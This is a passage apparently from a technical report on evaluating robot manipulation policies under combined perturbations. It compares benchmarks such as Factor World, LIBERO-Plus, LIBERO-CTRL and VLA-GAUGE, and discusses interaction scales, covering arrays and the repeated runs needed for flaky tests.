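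The gap also appeared on a real robot, where π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts on trained pairs and 9 of 60 on new ones. In one rollout, the robot was told to put the blue cube on the green plate. It picked up the right cube but put it on the blue plate, as in training. Scoring the object and the destination separately would show that it had followed half the instruction. A different training method raised the score on new pairs to 43 of 60, so the failure is not a fixed limit of such models.

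The same thing can happen with an object and its position. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) describes a test in which the policy SmolVLA trained with each object in three of five table regions. Its success rate was 44% on those pairings and zero when the objects appeared in the other two regions, although training had included every object and every region.

Some policies adapt to a new target. In *InstructMove* (2026), a policy lifted a newly named object in 53% of attempts and the original object in 48%. It still often grasped something when the instruction had no valid target, so a successful grasp alone doesn't prove that the robot followed the instruction.

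Newer tests also vary how the robot should do the task. *RoboInF* (2026) has eight tasks, each with six to twelve instructions, and the robot starts from exactly the same scene for every instruction in a task. The instructions specify details such as the order in which to press switches, the route to take or how far to open something. The robot passes only if it completes the task and meets every condition. The robot policies π0.5 and OpenWAM and the general models GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Flash all completed tasks more often than they followed the instructions in full.

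## Success rates when two conditions change together

Two studies seem to disagree about how often a policy succeeds when two conditions, such as lighting and camera position, change together. One found that two changes together are usually no harder than the harder one alone. The other found that pairs of changes lower the success rate more than their separate effects predict. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared the joint success rate with different baselines.

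### Factor World: no harder than the harder change

*Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (Xie, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced a set of simulated robot tasks called Factor World. Its experiment on pairs of factors used three tasks (moving a block to a goal, moving a block between bins and opening a door) and seven factors: background, lighting, distractors, table texture, object texture, table position and camera position. The policies were small neural networks trained to copy scripted demonstrations. They received a low-resolution image and readings from the robot's hand, but no instruction.

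Seven factors form 21 pairs. For each pair, Xie and colleagues compared the success rate with both factors changed, P(A and B), with the rate under the harder factor alone:

(P(A and B) − min(P(A), P(B))) / min(P(A), P(B))

If a policy succeeds in 80% of rollouts with new distractors, 60% with a new table texture and 57% with both, the change in success rate relative to the harder factor alone is (57 − 60) / 60, or −5%. This change was between −6% and 6% in 16 of the 21 pairs. Of the other five, new distractors with a new object texture and new distractors with new lighting were easier than the harder factor alone, so the success rate fell by more than 6% in at most three pairs. Xie and colleagues concluded that researchers can study the factors one at a time, and that progress on one may carry over to scenes where several change.

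Another test used a real robot that followed instructions such as "pick pepsi can", with a policy trained on more than 115,000 human demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 91.7% of attempts in familiar conditions and 52.8% with a new table texture. It succeeded in 55.6% with both a new table texture and a new background, and in 50.0% with a new table texture and new distractors.

These figures are weak evidence because the samples are small. They match 19, 20 and 18 successes in 36 attempts, so each pair differs from the table texture alone by one rollout. The new background alone gave 88.9% and the new distractors alone gave 80.6%. Multiplying each by the table texture's 52.8% predicts 47% and 43% for the pairs. With 36 attempts, the standard error is about 8 points, too large to distinguish those predictions from the 52.8% expected if the second change had no effect.

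### LIBERO-Plus: worse than the product

Fei and colleagues ran a larger experiment on a single policy, OpenVLA-OFT, as part of LIBERO-Plus. They changed the object layout, background, lighting, camera position, arm starting pose and image noise, first one at a time and then in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 rollouts for each condition. They left out reworded instructions because the policy makes little use of its instructions, so its scores on reworded ones could be misleading.

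The table shows seven of the 15 pairs. The success rates are from the study, and the last three columns are calculations from them.

| Changes | Each alone | Both | Below the harder change | Product of the two rates | Below the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background, lighting | 85.75%, 82.10% | 67.10% | 18% | 70.4% | 3.3 points |
| Layout, lighting | 71.75%, 82.10% | 57.20% | 20% | 58.9% | 1.7 points |
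| Background, noise | 85.75%, 71.50% | 51.05% | 29% | 61.3% | 10.3 points |
| Background, camera | 85.75%, 57.30% | 37.70% | 34% | 49.1% | 11.4 points |
| Layout, noise | 71.75%, 71.50% | 44.55% | 38% | 51.3% | 6.8 points |
| Arm pose, noise | 39.10%, 71.50% | 22.15% | 43% | 28.0% | 5.8 points |
| Camera, arm pose | 57.30%, 39.10% | 19.05% | 51% | 22.4% | 3.4 points |

Fei and colleagues define a "compositionality gap" using only successes. The measure pools the successes from equal numbers of rollouts with no change, with A alone, with B alone and with both. The gap is the share of those successes that had both changes, minus the product of the share that had A and the share that had B. This is the covariance of A and B among the successes.

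The success rate is 97.1% with neither change, 57.3% with only a new camera position, 85.75% with only a new background and 37.7% with both. Of the pooled successes, 34.2% had a new camera position, 44.4% had a new background and 13.6% had both. If the two changes were independent among the successes, 15.2% (34.2% of 44.4%) would have both, so the gap is −1.6 points. The gap is negative whenever the success rate with both changes times the rate with neither is smaller than the product of the two single-change rates. Here, those products are 0.377 × 0.971 = 0.366 and 0.573 × 0.8575 = 0.491.

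The paper's heatmap uses a simpler version, the joint rate minus the product of the two single rates, which gives −11.4 points for this pair. This version is slightly more lenient because it double-counts the 2.9% of rollouts that fail without any change. If neither change had any effect, the joint rate and both single rates would be 97.1%, but the product of the single rates would be 94.3%, so the pair would appear to do better than expected.

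Fei and colleagues used a chi-squared test to check whether the gaps could be due to chance. The test compares observed counts with the counts expected if two things are unrelated. Each condition had 2,000 rollouts. With both the camera and the background changed, the policy succeeded 754 times, compared with about 844 expected. The p-value, the probability of a discrepancy at least this large arising by chance, was about 3 in 10 million. Twelve of the 15 pairs had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. The three exceptions were lighting paired with layout, background and arm pose.

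The test is cautious because it uses only the number of successes and ignores how many rollouts failed. A calculation that includes the failures gives the three lighting pairs p-values below 0.05 as well, though it assumes all the rollouts are independent. Rollouts of the same task probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the evidence weaker than either calculation suggests.

### The same results on both yardsticks

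Factor World compares each pair of changes with the harder change alone, while LIBERO-Plus compares it with essentially the product of the two separate success rates. By Factor World's formula, all 15 LIBERO-Plus pairs are between 18% and 51% below the harder change, so none would fall within Factor World's 6% band. The two studies' results therefore differ even when the same formula is used.

The same 15 pairs fall only about 2 to 11 points short of the simple product. The ranking also changes, with camera and arm pose going from the worst pair on the first measure to one of the mildest.

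Much of the shortfall relative to the harder change alone is what would result if the two success rates multiplied. The joint rate would then fall below the harder change's rate by a percentage equal to the easier change's failure rate. In LIBERO-Plus, that alone would put the pairs 14% to 43% below the harder change. If the policy succeeds 95% of the time under the easier change, the shortfall is only 5%, and the pair counts as "no harder" in Factor World.

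A policy with mild weaknesses can therefore meet both criteria. In Factor World, changing a single factor lowered success rates by up to 40 points when the policies had trained in five environments, but by less than 10 points when they had trained in 100. Many of the 16 pairs may also be consistent with multiplication.

### Two weaknesses or one joint cause

Two changes can lower the joint success rate even if no failure needs both. For example, in a set of 100 kitchen scenes, dim light alone might make the robot fail in 20 and a shifted camera alone in 30. With both changes, the number of failures depends on how many scenes those two groups share.

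| Which scenes fail | Failures with both changes | Joint success | Scenes that fail only with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 are all among the 30 | 30 | 70% | 0 |
| Six scenes are in both groups | 44 | 56% | 0 |
| No scene is in both groups | 50 | 50% | 0 |
| The 20 are among the 30, and 14 other scenes need both changes | 44 | 56% | 14 |

In the top row the joint rate equals the rate under the harder change. In the next row the weaknesses are independent, and the joint rate equals the product, 0.8 × 0.7. Pharmacologists use one formula for both cases. In Bliss's model of two drugs that act independently, which *Drug Combinations* describes, the share of patients affected by both is

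E₁ + E₂ × (1 − E₁) × (1 − r),

where E₁ is the share affected by the stronger drug, E₂ the share affected by the weaker one, and r the correlation between susceptibility to the two. With E₁ = 0.3 and E₂ = 0.2, r = 1 gives 30% and r = 0 gives 44%. The two robot studies' yardsticks thus correspond to different assumptions about whether the same scenes are vulnerable to both changes.

The bottom row shows that the joint success rate can also be 56% when there are 14 scenes in which the robot handles either change alone but fails with both. The number of such scenes matters more than the average to a tester using covering arrays, because tests that change one condition at a time would miss all 14.

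There is a way to prove from averages alone that some failures need both changes. A scene that fails with both but doesn't need both must also fail with at least one change alone. The number of such scenes cannot exceed the two single failure counts added together, which is 50 in the example. If 60 scenes fail with both changes, at least 10 must need both. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, give this condition for epidemiology as

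p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ > 0,

where p₁₁ is the rate of the outcome with both exposures, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ are the rates with one. The size of the excess is a lower bound on the share of cases that need both.

For two of the 15 LIBERO-Plus pairs, the failure rate with both changes clearly exceeds the sum of the failure rates with each change alone. Changing the camera and background together made 62.3% of rollouts fail, compared with 42.7% for the camera alone and 14.25% for the background alone, an excess of about 5.4 points. For noise and background, the excess is 6.2 points. Both excesses are more than three standard errors above zero. Background with layout and background with lighting also exceed the sum, but by less than one point, which could easily be chance.

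The proof assumes that the rollouts with two changes drew from the same range of settings as those with one. This matters because OpenVLA-OFT's single-change success rates differ by 2 to 7 points between the paper's main results and its pair experiment. With a new background, for instance, it succeeded in 92.4% of rollouts in one and 85.75% in the other. A different mix of settings could therefore produce an excess of 5 or 6 points. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) linked single and joint results for the same starting scene and settings in its tests of six changes, and notes that LIBERO-Plus did not.

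If the excess is real, it involves a new background, which was the mildest of the six changes by itself but appears in both of the clear pairs. A tester who ranked factors by their separate effects would have put it last. Background appears in both pairs partly because a joint failure rate can more easily exceed the sum of the two single rates when single failures are rare. For camera and arm pose, the single failure rates add up to 103.6%, so the joint rate could not exceed their sum, however many failures needed both changes.

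### "Interaction" depends on the scale

Researchers often report that two factors "interact" without saying what result they would expect if the factors did not. VanderWeele and Knol use lung cancer data to show how much this matters. The risk was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had contact with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The combined risk is much higher than the roughly 1.5% predicted by adding the separate effects, but lower than the roughly 5.8% predicted by multiplying the relative risks.

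If both factors have an effect, they must interact on at least one of these two scales. Saying that lighting and camera position interact is therefore uninformative unless the tester names the scale.

The result also depends on whether one multiplies success rates or failure rates. Fei and colleagues multiply success rates, but epidemiologists usually multiply risks. Multiplying the relative risks of failure for camera and background predicts an impossible failure rate of 210%. The actual failure rate of 62.3% would then be far better than expected, although this pair has the largest shortfall by the LIBERO-Plus measure.

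*ROBOGATE* (2026) uses a third scale by fitting a logistic regression, which adds effects on the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate). Higher friction raised the success rate, and greater mass lowered it. The term for friction times mass was negative, with a z-score of −10.00.

The negative interaction term means that extra friction helps less with heavy objects. On the log-odds scale, a slippery, heavy object therefore does slightly better than the sum of the two separate effects predicts, even if it is still the hardest object to grasp. The paper interprets the term the opposite way, as evidence that low friction and high mass together are worse than their separate effects predict. None of these regression terms shows whether a particular failure needed both conditions.

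### How training may explain the difference

The different measures don't fully explain the difference in results, since LIBERO-Plus also found joint success rates below the product of the separate rates. The policies were also trained on very different data. Xie and colleagues trained theirs in 5 to 100 environments that varied every factor, so the policies had already seen the table texture change many times before they were tested on a new one. OpenVLA-OFT was trained on LIBERO's standard demonstrations, which vary such conditions much less.

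Training data affect how well a policy handles single changes. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations with varied scenes, cameras and noise, and its success rate under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Rates this high would bring the two yardsticks closer together, but the retraining results cover only one change at a time, so they don't show whether any joint causes of failure disappeared.

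Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) give more direct evidence in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*. They trained a real robot on individual values of factors such as object type and table height, then tested it on combinations missing from that training. It succeeded in 59 of 90 cases when the training also included a large existing robot data set, and in 28 of 90 without it. A policy trained on the same amount of new data without deliberate variation succeeded in 22. Broad prior data seems to help a policy handle new combinations of conditions it has seen separately.

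Success when each condition changes alone does not guarantee success when both change together, as the cube and plate experiment by Yang and colleagues showed. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* also reports failures by SmolVLA on new pairings of object and table region. The robot still grasped something fairly often, so it had kept much of its ability to grasp but no longer chose the object by the instruction. Such a failure depends on the combination, and different training could remove it or move it to another pair.

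The size of the changes may matter too. In Factor World's single-factor tests, the camera moved by at most 2.5 centimetres along each axis, while LIBERO-Plus moves it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. When Xie and colleagues widened the range of camera or table positions in equal steps, the loss in success roughly doubled with each step. Two small changes may leave enough of the usual view for the policy to succeed, but two large ones can remove too much of it.

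Nobody has separated these explanations. Doing so would require training the same policy once on narrow data and once on varied data, then testing both versions on the same pairs of changes at several sizes.

### What pair averages say about the few-factor assumption

NIST's researchers counted the conditions behind individual failures, which can't be worked out from average success rates. When the camera and background both changed, 62 of every 100 rollouts failed, and the average rates are consistent with anywhere from 5 to 57 of every 100 failing only because both changes were present. Failures that need both changes could therefore be a small minority of the failures or nearly all of them. The range would narrow to between 8 and 20 if a second change never made an otherwise failing rollout succeed, but Sawada and Kasahara's matched tests show that it sometimes does.

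Even when a failure needs both changes, those two changes may not be enough to cause it. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, define a minimal sufficient cause as a set of conditions that always produces the outcome and has no smaller subset that does. A failure-triggering combination is the same idea applied to testing. A new camera position combined with a new background doesn't qualify, because the policy still succeeded in 37.7% of rollouts with both. Failure also depends on something else, such as the task, the particular texture or how far the camera moved.

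If the texture or the camera angle determines the result, testing finer values of the two existing factors could reveal a two-factor trigger. If the task determines it, the trigger has three factors, and a pairwise array might never include it. VanderWeele and Richardson similarly argue that a set of causes is unlikely to be sufficient across a whole population of people, so different groups need different sets.

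The single-change results support part of the few-factor assumption. Changing only the arm's starting pose made OpenVLA-OFT fail in about 61% of rollouts, so many of its failures need only one change from the standard scene. But pair averages can't show the largest number of factors a failure might need. The robot in the earlier invented example, whose small errors add up until the grasp fails, would succeed in every test of one or two changes, and its joint rates would match both yardsticks, but it would fail whenever seven things changed at once.

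## Success and failure when many conditions change at once

To find out whether a failure occurs only when several changes are combined, a tester has to run the same starting scene under each change alone and under all of them together. Sawada and Kasahara did this with six changes in the LIBERO-CTRL benchmark. Other benchmarks do only part of this. Chen and colleagues compare every perturbed rollout in LIBERO-MOR with an unperturbed one from the same scene, but they make only one change at a time. Colosseum V2, by Morgan and colleagues, applies all its perturbations together in one condition, but doesn't match those runs case by case with the single-change runs.

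### Seven tests for each starting scene

LIBERO-CTRL takes 40 LIBERO tasks and ten starting scenes for each, which makes 400 cases. It has six kinds of change:

- camera: a different angle, distance or aim
- lighting: different brightness, colour or direction
- robot: a different starting pose for the hand
- sensor: noise, blur or compression in the camera image
- actuation: movements that lag behind the commands or deviate from them
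- language: a paraphrase with the same meaning

Each policy attempts every case seven times, once under each of six changes alone and once under all six together. The joint rollout reuses the settings from the six single-change rollouts. For example, if the camera moved 5 degrees to the left in the camera rollout, it moves 5 degrees to the left in the joint rollout.

Sawada and Kasahara did this at mild, medium and strong severity, which makes 7 × 400 × 3 = 8,400 rollouts per policy. Each policy also ran 2,000 unperturbed rollouts, bringing the total for all six policies to 62,400.

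To make severities comparable, the benchmark divides the shift in each parameter by a fixed unit, such as 3.48 degrees for the camera's sideways angle, and treats the results as coordinates of a vector whose length is 2 for a mild change, 4 for a medium one and 8 for a strong one. A strong camera change could turn the camera 27.9 degrees sideways and alter nothing else, or turn it about 12.5 degrees and shift the other four camera parameters equally far on this scale. Mild actuation changes put the hand about 1 centimetre off its path, and strong ones about 4 centimetres. Paraphrases have no numerical scale. Mild ones replace words, and stronger ones also restructure phrases and then whole sentences.

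### Three success rates from six cases

The analysis compares three numbers. The first is the product of the six single-change success rates, which is the share of cases that would succeed under each change separately if failures were independent. The second is the share that actually succeeded under each change separately. The third is the share that succeeded with all six changes at once.

Sawada and Kasahara illustrate them with six invented cases:

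| Change | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Lighting | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Robot | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Sensor, actuation or language | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| All six | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |

Three of the changes have a success rate of 5/6 and the other three have a rate of 1, so the product of the six rates is (5/6)³ = 0.579. Cases 1, 4 and 5 pass all the single-change tests, a rate of 3/6 = 0.500. Only cases 1 and 5 pass the joint test, a rate of 2/6 = 0.333.

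The share of cases that passed every single-change test is lower than the product because the three failures occurred in three different cases. If all three had occurred in case 2, five of the six cases would have passed every single-change test, a share of 0.833, and the product would still have been 0.579. In the real experiment, failures tended to occur in the same cases. For five of the six policies, the share that passed every single-change test was above the product at all three severities. The difference was 4.6 percentage points for OpenVLA-OFT at mild severity.

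### Opposite changes that cancel

Case 4 is an emergent failure because the policy succeeds under each change alone but fails when they are applied together. The opposite is a compensated success, where the policy fails under at least one change alone but succeeds under all of them together.

The example contains no compensated success, but suppose case 2 had passed the joint test. The joint success rate would then have been 0.500, the same as the share of cases that passed every single-change test. Anyone looking only at the two rates would conclude that combining the changes made no difference, although in two of the six cases the joint result was the opposite of what the single-change tests suggested.

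For OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, 54 emergent failures and 55 compensated successes nearly cancelled out. The joint success rate was within a quarter of a percentage point of the share of cases that survived every change singly, yet 109 of the 400 cases had a different outcome when the changes were combined. The table gives this result and four others, and its last column is the first rate minus the second.

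| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | All changed outcomes | Net difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75% | 8.75% | 18.5% | −1.0 points |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5% | 12.5% | 29.0% | −4.0 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.5% | 13.75% | 27.25% | +0.25 points |
| π0.5, medium | 20.25% | 13.25% | 33.5% | −7.0 points |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.5% | −11.0 points |

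VLA-JEPA at medium severity had the highest share of changed outcomes in the study, at 34.5%. The net difference was statistically distinguishable from zero in ten of the 18 combinations of policy and severity. Some differences were gains. At medium severity, SmolVLA succeeded in the joint test 5.5 percentage points more often than it succeeded under every change tested separately.

A low share of changed outcomes can mean that a policy fails almost everything. PredVLA, a policy with only 0.68 million parameters, failed nearly all cases when only the instruction was reworded, so few cases were left that could become emergent failures. Its joint success rate was at most 1.2% at any severity, and at most 1.25% of its cases changed outcome.

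Compensated successes could have several causes, which LIBERO-CTRL doesn't separate. Two errors may offset each other, as when the hand starts too far to the left and a shifted camera makes the robot aim too far to the right. Some changes make the task easier. For example, Morgan and colleagues found that a larger banana was easier to scoop up. And if a grasp barely succeeds or fails, almost any further change may reverse the result.

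### Three-quarters of the joint failures

At mild severity, 75% of VLA-JEPA's joint failures were cases that had passed every single-change test. The published rates give these counts:

| Single-change tests | Passed jointly | Failed jointly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all six | 313 | 39 | 352 |
| Failed at least one | 35 | 13 | 48 |
| Total | 348 | 52 | 400 |

Of the 52 cases that failed the joint test, 39 (75%) had passed all the single tests, so a tester who relied on the single tests would have missed them. But 352 of the 400 cases, or 88%, had passed all the single tests, so about 88% of the joint failures would have come from this group if those tests had no predictive value. The single tests did help a little. Cases that had failed at least one of them failed the joint test 27% of the time, compared with 11% for cases that had passed them all.

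### How much could be chance?

VLA-JEPA, π0.5 and SmolVLA choose their actions partly at random, so a case might pass six tests and fail the seventh by chance. Sawada and Kasahara repeated all 8,400 perturbed rollouts for each of these policies with a new random seed. The share of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 points and the share of compensated successes by at most 2.75 points. The net differences were less stable. For π0.5 at medium severity, the loss shrank from 7 points to 3, and SmolVLA's gain was no longer distinguishable from zero.

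Stable rates don't show that the same cases failed again. If a policy failed in a random tenth of its rollouts, about 10% would fail in each run, but they would mostly be different cases. For VLA-JEPA at mild severity, 21.9% of cases would have changed outcome if single and joint results had been unrelated. The actual figure was 18.5%, so chance may have played a large part. Counting how many emergent failures recurred in the second run would be a better test.

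OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA don't choose actions at random, so randomness in the policy cannot explain their results. The simulator might still vary. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) describes a rerun of one published policy on the researchers' own computers, with the official random seeds and simulator setup. The scores on three tasks differed from the published ones by more than 27%, possibly because the simulator drew light and shadow slightly differently.

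The changed outcomes do not come mainly from scenes that were already too hard for the policy. When Sawada and Kasahara kept only the starting scenes in which the policy succeeded without any change, the rates stayed nearly the same in almost all conditions.

### What this means for the few-factor assumption

If the OpenVLA-OFT results at medium severity are repeatable, each of the 54 emergent failures needs at least two of the six changes, so single-change tests could not have found them. But the experiment included no combinations of two to five changes, so nobody knows whether these failures need two changes or all six. If two are enough, the few-factor assumption holds and a pairwise array is a good choice, but a short covering array would offer little protection if most of the failures need five or six.

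The 55 compensated successes cause a different problem, because they mean that failures that seem to involve one factor may involve two or more. A trigger has to cause failure wherever it occurs, so if a case fails with only the camera shifted but passes with all six changes, "shifted camera" cannot be the whole trigger. The failure must also depend on at least one other factor having its normal value, as in "shifted camera and normal light".

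If each change counts as a factor with two values, on and off, the seven tests already form a pairwise covering array. For any two factors, the joint test has both on, their single tests have one on and one off, and the other single tests have both off. If a case passes all seven tests and the results are repeatable, no single value or pair of values is enough to make it fail. It could still fail with the camera and lighting changed and everything else normal, but that failure would also depend on a third factor being normal. The seven tests can miss such failures because they cover only five of the eight on/off combinations of any three factors.

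The number of changes needed to cause a failure also depends on how the benchmark groups parameters. Its camera change covers five parameters and its sensor change covers four, so a failure that needs two changes here could need more than two factors in a model that splits these groups.

### Retesting subsets of the changes

Sawada and Kasahara note that finding the responsible changes would take targeted tests of smaller combinations. The experiment is straightforward: take a case with an emergent failure, keep its starting scene and settings, and run every subset of the six changes. There are 2⁶ = 64 subsets, including the one with no changes:

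| Changes applied | Subsets | Tested in LIBERO-CTRL's perturbed rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 6 | yes |
| 2 | 15 | no |
| 3 | 20 | no |
| 4 | 15 | no |
| 5 | 6 | no |
| 6 | 1 | yes |

Testing the subsets with two to five changes requires 56 new rollouts per case. OpenVLA-OFT had 54 emergent failures at medium severity, so testing them all would take 3,024 rollouts, or about 17 hours on one simulator at 20 seconds per rollout.

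Suppose the smallest subset that fails consists of the camera and robot changes. The tester then looks at all 16 subsets that contain both. If they all fail, the trigger has two factors. If the robot succeeds when the lighting changes too, the trigger also includes normal lighting and has at least three factors.

If all pairs and triples of changes passed but most larger subsets failed, whichever changes they contained, that would instead suggest small errors that add up, as in the earlier example of a robot hand that drifts 5 millimetres with each change.

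Retesting only the emergent failures could miss others, because a case that passed all seven original tests may still fail under some other subset of the factors. Running all 64 subsets on all 400 cases avoids this and takes 25,600 rollouts for each policy and severity, about six days on one simulator or an hour and a half on a hundred. The result would be a table like NIST's for a robot policy, showing the share of failures that need one factor, two factors and so on. For a policy that acts partly at random, each subset would need several runs.

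### VLA-GAUGE: choosing a few combinations to test

A tester with more than six factors can't run every subset. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) has 11 factors covering visual information, spatial structure and control, with 33 adjustable attributes and 268 values in total. The researchers searched for a few especially damaging combinations and ran those on 12 policies, rather than building a covering array.

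They measure damage with the R-Score from *CronusVLA* (2025), which compares a policy's performance under a change with its performance in the same scenes without the change. A score of 100 means the policy lost no performance, and 0 means it lost all of it. Scores can be slightly above 100 because some changes improve performance.

The search used the two policies that did best without perturbations, π0.5 and DeepThinkVLA, on 18 scenes. It had three steps:

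1. Test all 268 values one at a time. For each attribute, keep the values that hurt the two policies most and those that separate them most. Then rank the factors by how much damage they do.
2. Test all seven combinations of the three categories, with the most damaging factor standing in for each category. Keep the worst combination of one category, of two and of three.
3. Within each of these, start with the least damaging factor from every category and add the others one by one, from least to most damaging. Keep the worst combination along the way.

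"Worst" means the highest harmonic mean of the damage to the two policies, where damage is the share of performance lost. If one policy loses 90% and the other 10%, the ordinary average is 50% but the harmonic mean is only 18%, so a combination has to damage both policies to rank high. The search discards combinations that reduce both policies' performance to zero, since the policies can't be told apart when both fail completely.

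Xiao and colleagues applied the three remaining combinations to 270 scenes and ran each policy 50 times on each scene with each combination. In about half of these runs, some settings could also change partway through.

| Categories | Factors changed | Mean R-Score | π0.5 | X-VLA | GR00T 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | action noise, arm starting pose | 16.5 | 43.0 | 52.4 | 14.1 |
| Spatial, control | object size, action noise, image shift, vertical camera position | 8.5 | 17.7 | 3.5 | 17.6 |
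| All three | object size, background, action noise, occlusion, light direction, image shift, object colour, image noise | 2.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 7.7 |

The mean score fell from 16.5 to 2.9 as the number of categories in the combination rose from one to three. No policy came first on all three combinations. X-VLA had the best score on the first and nearly the worst on the last.

### Does the choice of combinations create the trend?

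The number of factors probably accounts for part of the fall in success. It rises with the number of categories, from two to four to eight, so the fall could come from either. The control category has only two factors to add, whereas a combination of all three categories can have up to 11. The search also had more candidates to choose from as categories were added (two, four and nine), which made it easier to find a very damaging one.

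The arm's starting pose appears only in the first of the three combinations, so the larger ones don't simply add factors to the smaller ones. X-VLA's drop from 52.4 to 3.5 may be due to the image shift or the new camera position alone.

Which factors change can matter more than how many. During the search, one combination of five factors reduced both reference policies' scores to zero, while the chosen combination of eight did not. A single factor can also cause much of the drop in scores. With only the most damaging control factor changed, π0.5 scored 34.8 on the 18 search scenes and DeepThinkVLA scored 15.5. With both control factors changed on all 270 scenes, they scored 43.0 and 12.8. These scores aren't directly comparable because the sets of scenes differ, but they don't suggest that changing the second factor lowered scores much further.

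However, one search rule made the fall less steep. It discarded combinations that reduced both reference policies to zero, including some of the most damaging large ones.

The R-Scores cannot reveal emergent failures either, because Xiao and colleagues didn't run all 12 policies on the same scenes under each change alone. Many of the policies also had low success rates without perturbations, so their rates could not fall much. The average was 22.3%, and Nora's was 6.6%, so a few successes can determine a policy's score.

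A fairer test of the trend would add the 11 factors one at a time in random order, with their values fixed, and record the score at every step. Averaging over ten such orders would separate the effect of the number of changes from the effect of particular factors. The ten orders would require at most 110 combinations, or 1,980 perturbed tasks on the 18 search scenes, less than half of the 4,824 used in the single-change step.

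## Repeated runs and tracing a failure to its cause

One run per row is enough for deterministic software, but many robot tests are flaky. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) defines a flaky test as one that can give different outcomes on two runs of the same program. A combination such as "dim light and shifted camera" might therefore fail in 10% of runs, and one successful rollout can't rule that out.

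### How many runs a row needs

Suppose a row fails in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent. All n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, this must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The table applies the formula to 125 rows, which are enough to cover all pairs of 20 four-valued factors. The times assume 20 seconds per simulated rollout and 14.8 rollouts an hour on a hand-reset robot working nonstop.

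| Failure rate | Runs per row | Rollouts for 125 rows | One simulator | One robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 625 | 3.5 hours | 42 hours |
| 10% | 29 | 3,625 | 20 hours | 10 days |
| 1% | 299 | 37,375 | 9 days | 105 days |

The 95% applies to each row separately. If ten rows each fail in 10% of their runs, running each row 29 times produces at least one failure in all ten only 62% of the time.

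The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a set of runs with no failures. A policy that succeeds in 15 out of 15 attempts could still fail 18% of the time, and Liao and colleagues estimate that evaluations usually run fewer than 15 per task. For Colosseum V2, Morgan and colleagues ran 200 simulated episodes for each pairing of task and perturbation, and 20 on the real robot. If none of these failed, failure rates above 1.5% and 14%, respectively, would be implausible. Their simulator runs many scenes in parallel and finishes an evaluation of this size in under half a day, so it would be practical to simulate 200 runs for each of 125 rows (25,000 rollouts).

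A tester who only wants to know whether a row can fail can stop at its first failure. A row that fails half the time then takes two runs on average, but a row that never fails still takes all 29. Stopping early also helps when comparing two policies. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a sequential test that needs 10 to 50 trials and reduces the number of trials by up to 32% without losing accuracy. It also cites an audit of LIBERO results in which many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

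Runs on a robot aren't always independent. *Assurances in Software Testing* distinguishes tests that fail randomly with a constant probability from tests whose results depend on something that changes between runs. For example, a robot's motors warm up as it works. If a tester runs all 29 repeats of one row at the end of the day, the effect of warm motors may look like an effect of that row. Running the rows in random order, one repeat at a time, spreads such changes across all the rows, but the tester has to reset the scene more often.

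### Pooling runs by pair

The same pair of values appears in several rows, which can make many of these runs unnecessary. Two factors with four values each have 16 pairs of values, so each pair appears in about 125 / 16 ≈ 8 rows. Running every row four times takes 500 rollouts and gives each pair about 31 runs, enough to detect a 10% failure rate.

Eight rows is only an average, and some combinations may appear in just one or two. A tester who wants a guarantee can use an array of higher index, in which every combination appears at least λ times. *Upper Bounds for Covering Arrays of Higher Index* shows that the number of rows need not grow in proportion to λ. For 2,000 seven-valued factors at strength six, raising λ from 1 to 10 raises the upper bound only from about 6.0 to 9.1 million rows. For the 20 four-valued factors, the paper's random argument gives a list of about 800 tests in which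 every pair of values appears at least 29 times. Running the planned 28-test array 29 times would take about as many rollouts (812), but it would test each pair in the same few scenes, while the longer list would test it in many.

That variety matters because pooling treats rows as repeats of one experiment, although the other 18 factors differ between them. If the policy fails 10% of the time under dim light with a shifted camera, whatever else is in the scene, pooling is harmless. But if it fails 80% of the time on a marble table and never on the other three tables, the average failure rate is 20%, which is wrong for every table. There is also a 10% chance that none of eight randomly filled rows has a marble table, and then the pair looks safe however often the tester repeats those rows.

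With 500 rollouts, testing 500 different rows would reveal more kinds of failure than running 125 rows four times each. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) similarly notes that when testers compare policies, repeated trials in one environment measure performance only in that environment. But with only one run per row, the tester can't tell whether a row failed because of its values or by chance.

Pooling can detect a problem but rarely identifies its cause. Each rollout with 20 factors contains 190 pairs of factor values, so one failure raises the measured failure rate of all 190.

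### Tracing a failure when results repeat

In a deterministic system, a tester can narrow down the cause by elimination, crossing off every combination that appears in a passing test.

In the four-test array for light, camera and bowl, test 4 has dim light, a shifted camera and the bowl in its usual spot. Suppose it fails and the other three pass. Each of its three values also appears in a passing test, so no single value causes the failure on its own. But its three pairs of values appear in no other test, so any of them could be the cause, as could the combination of all three values.

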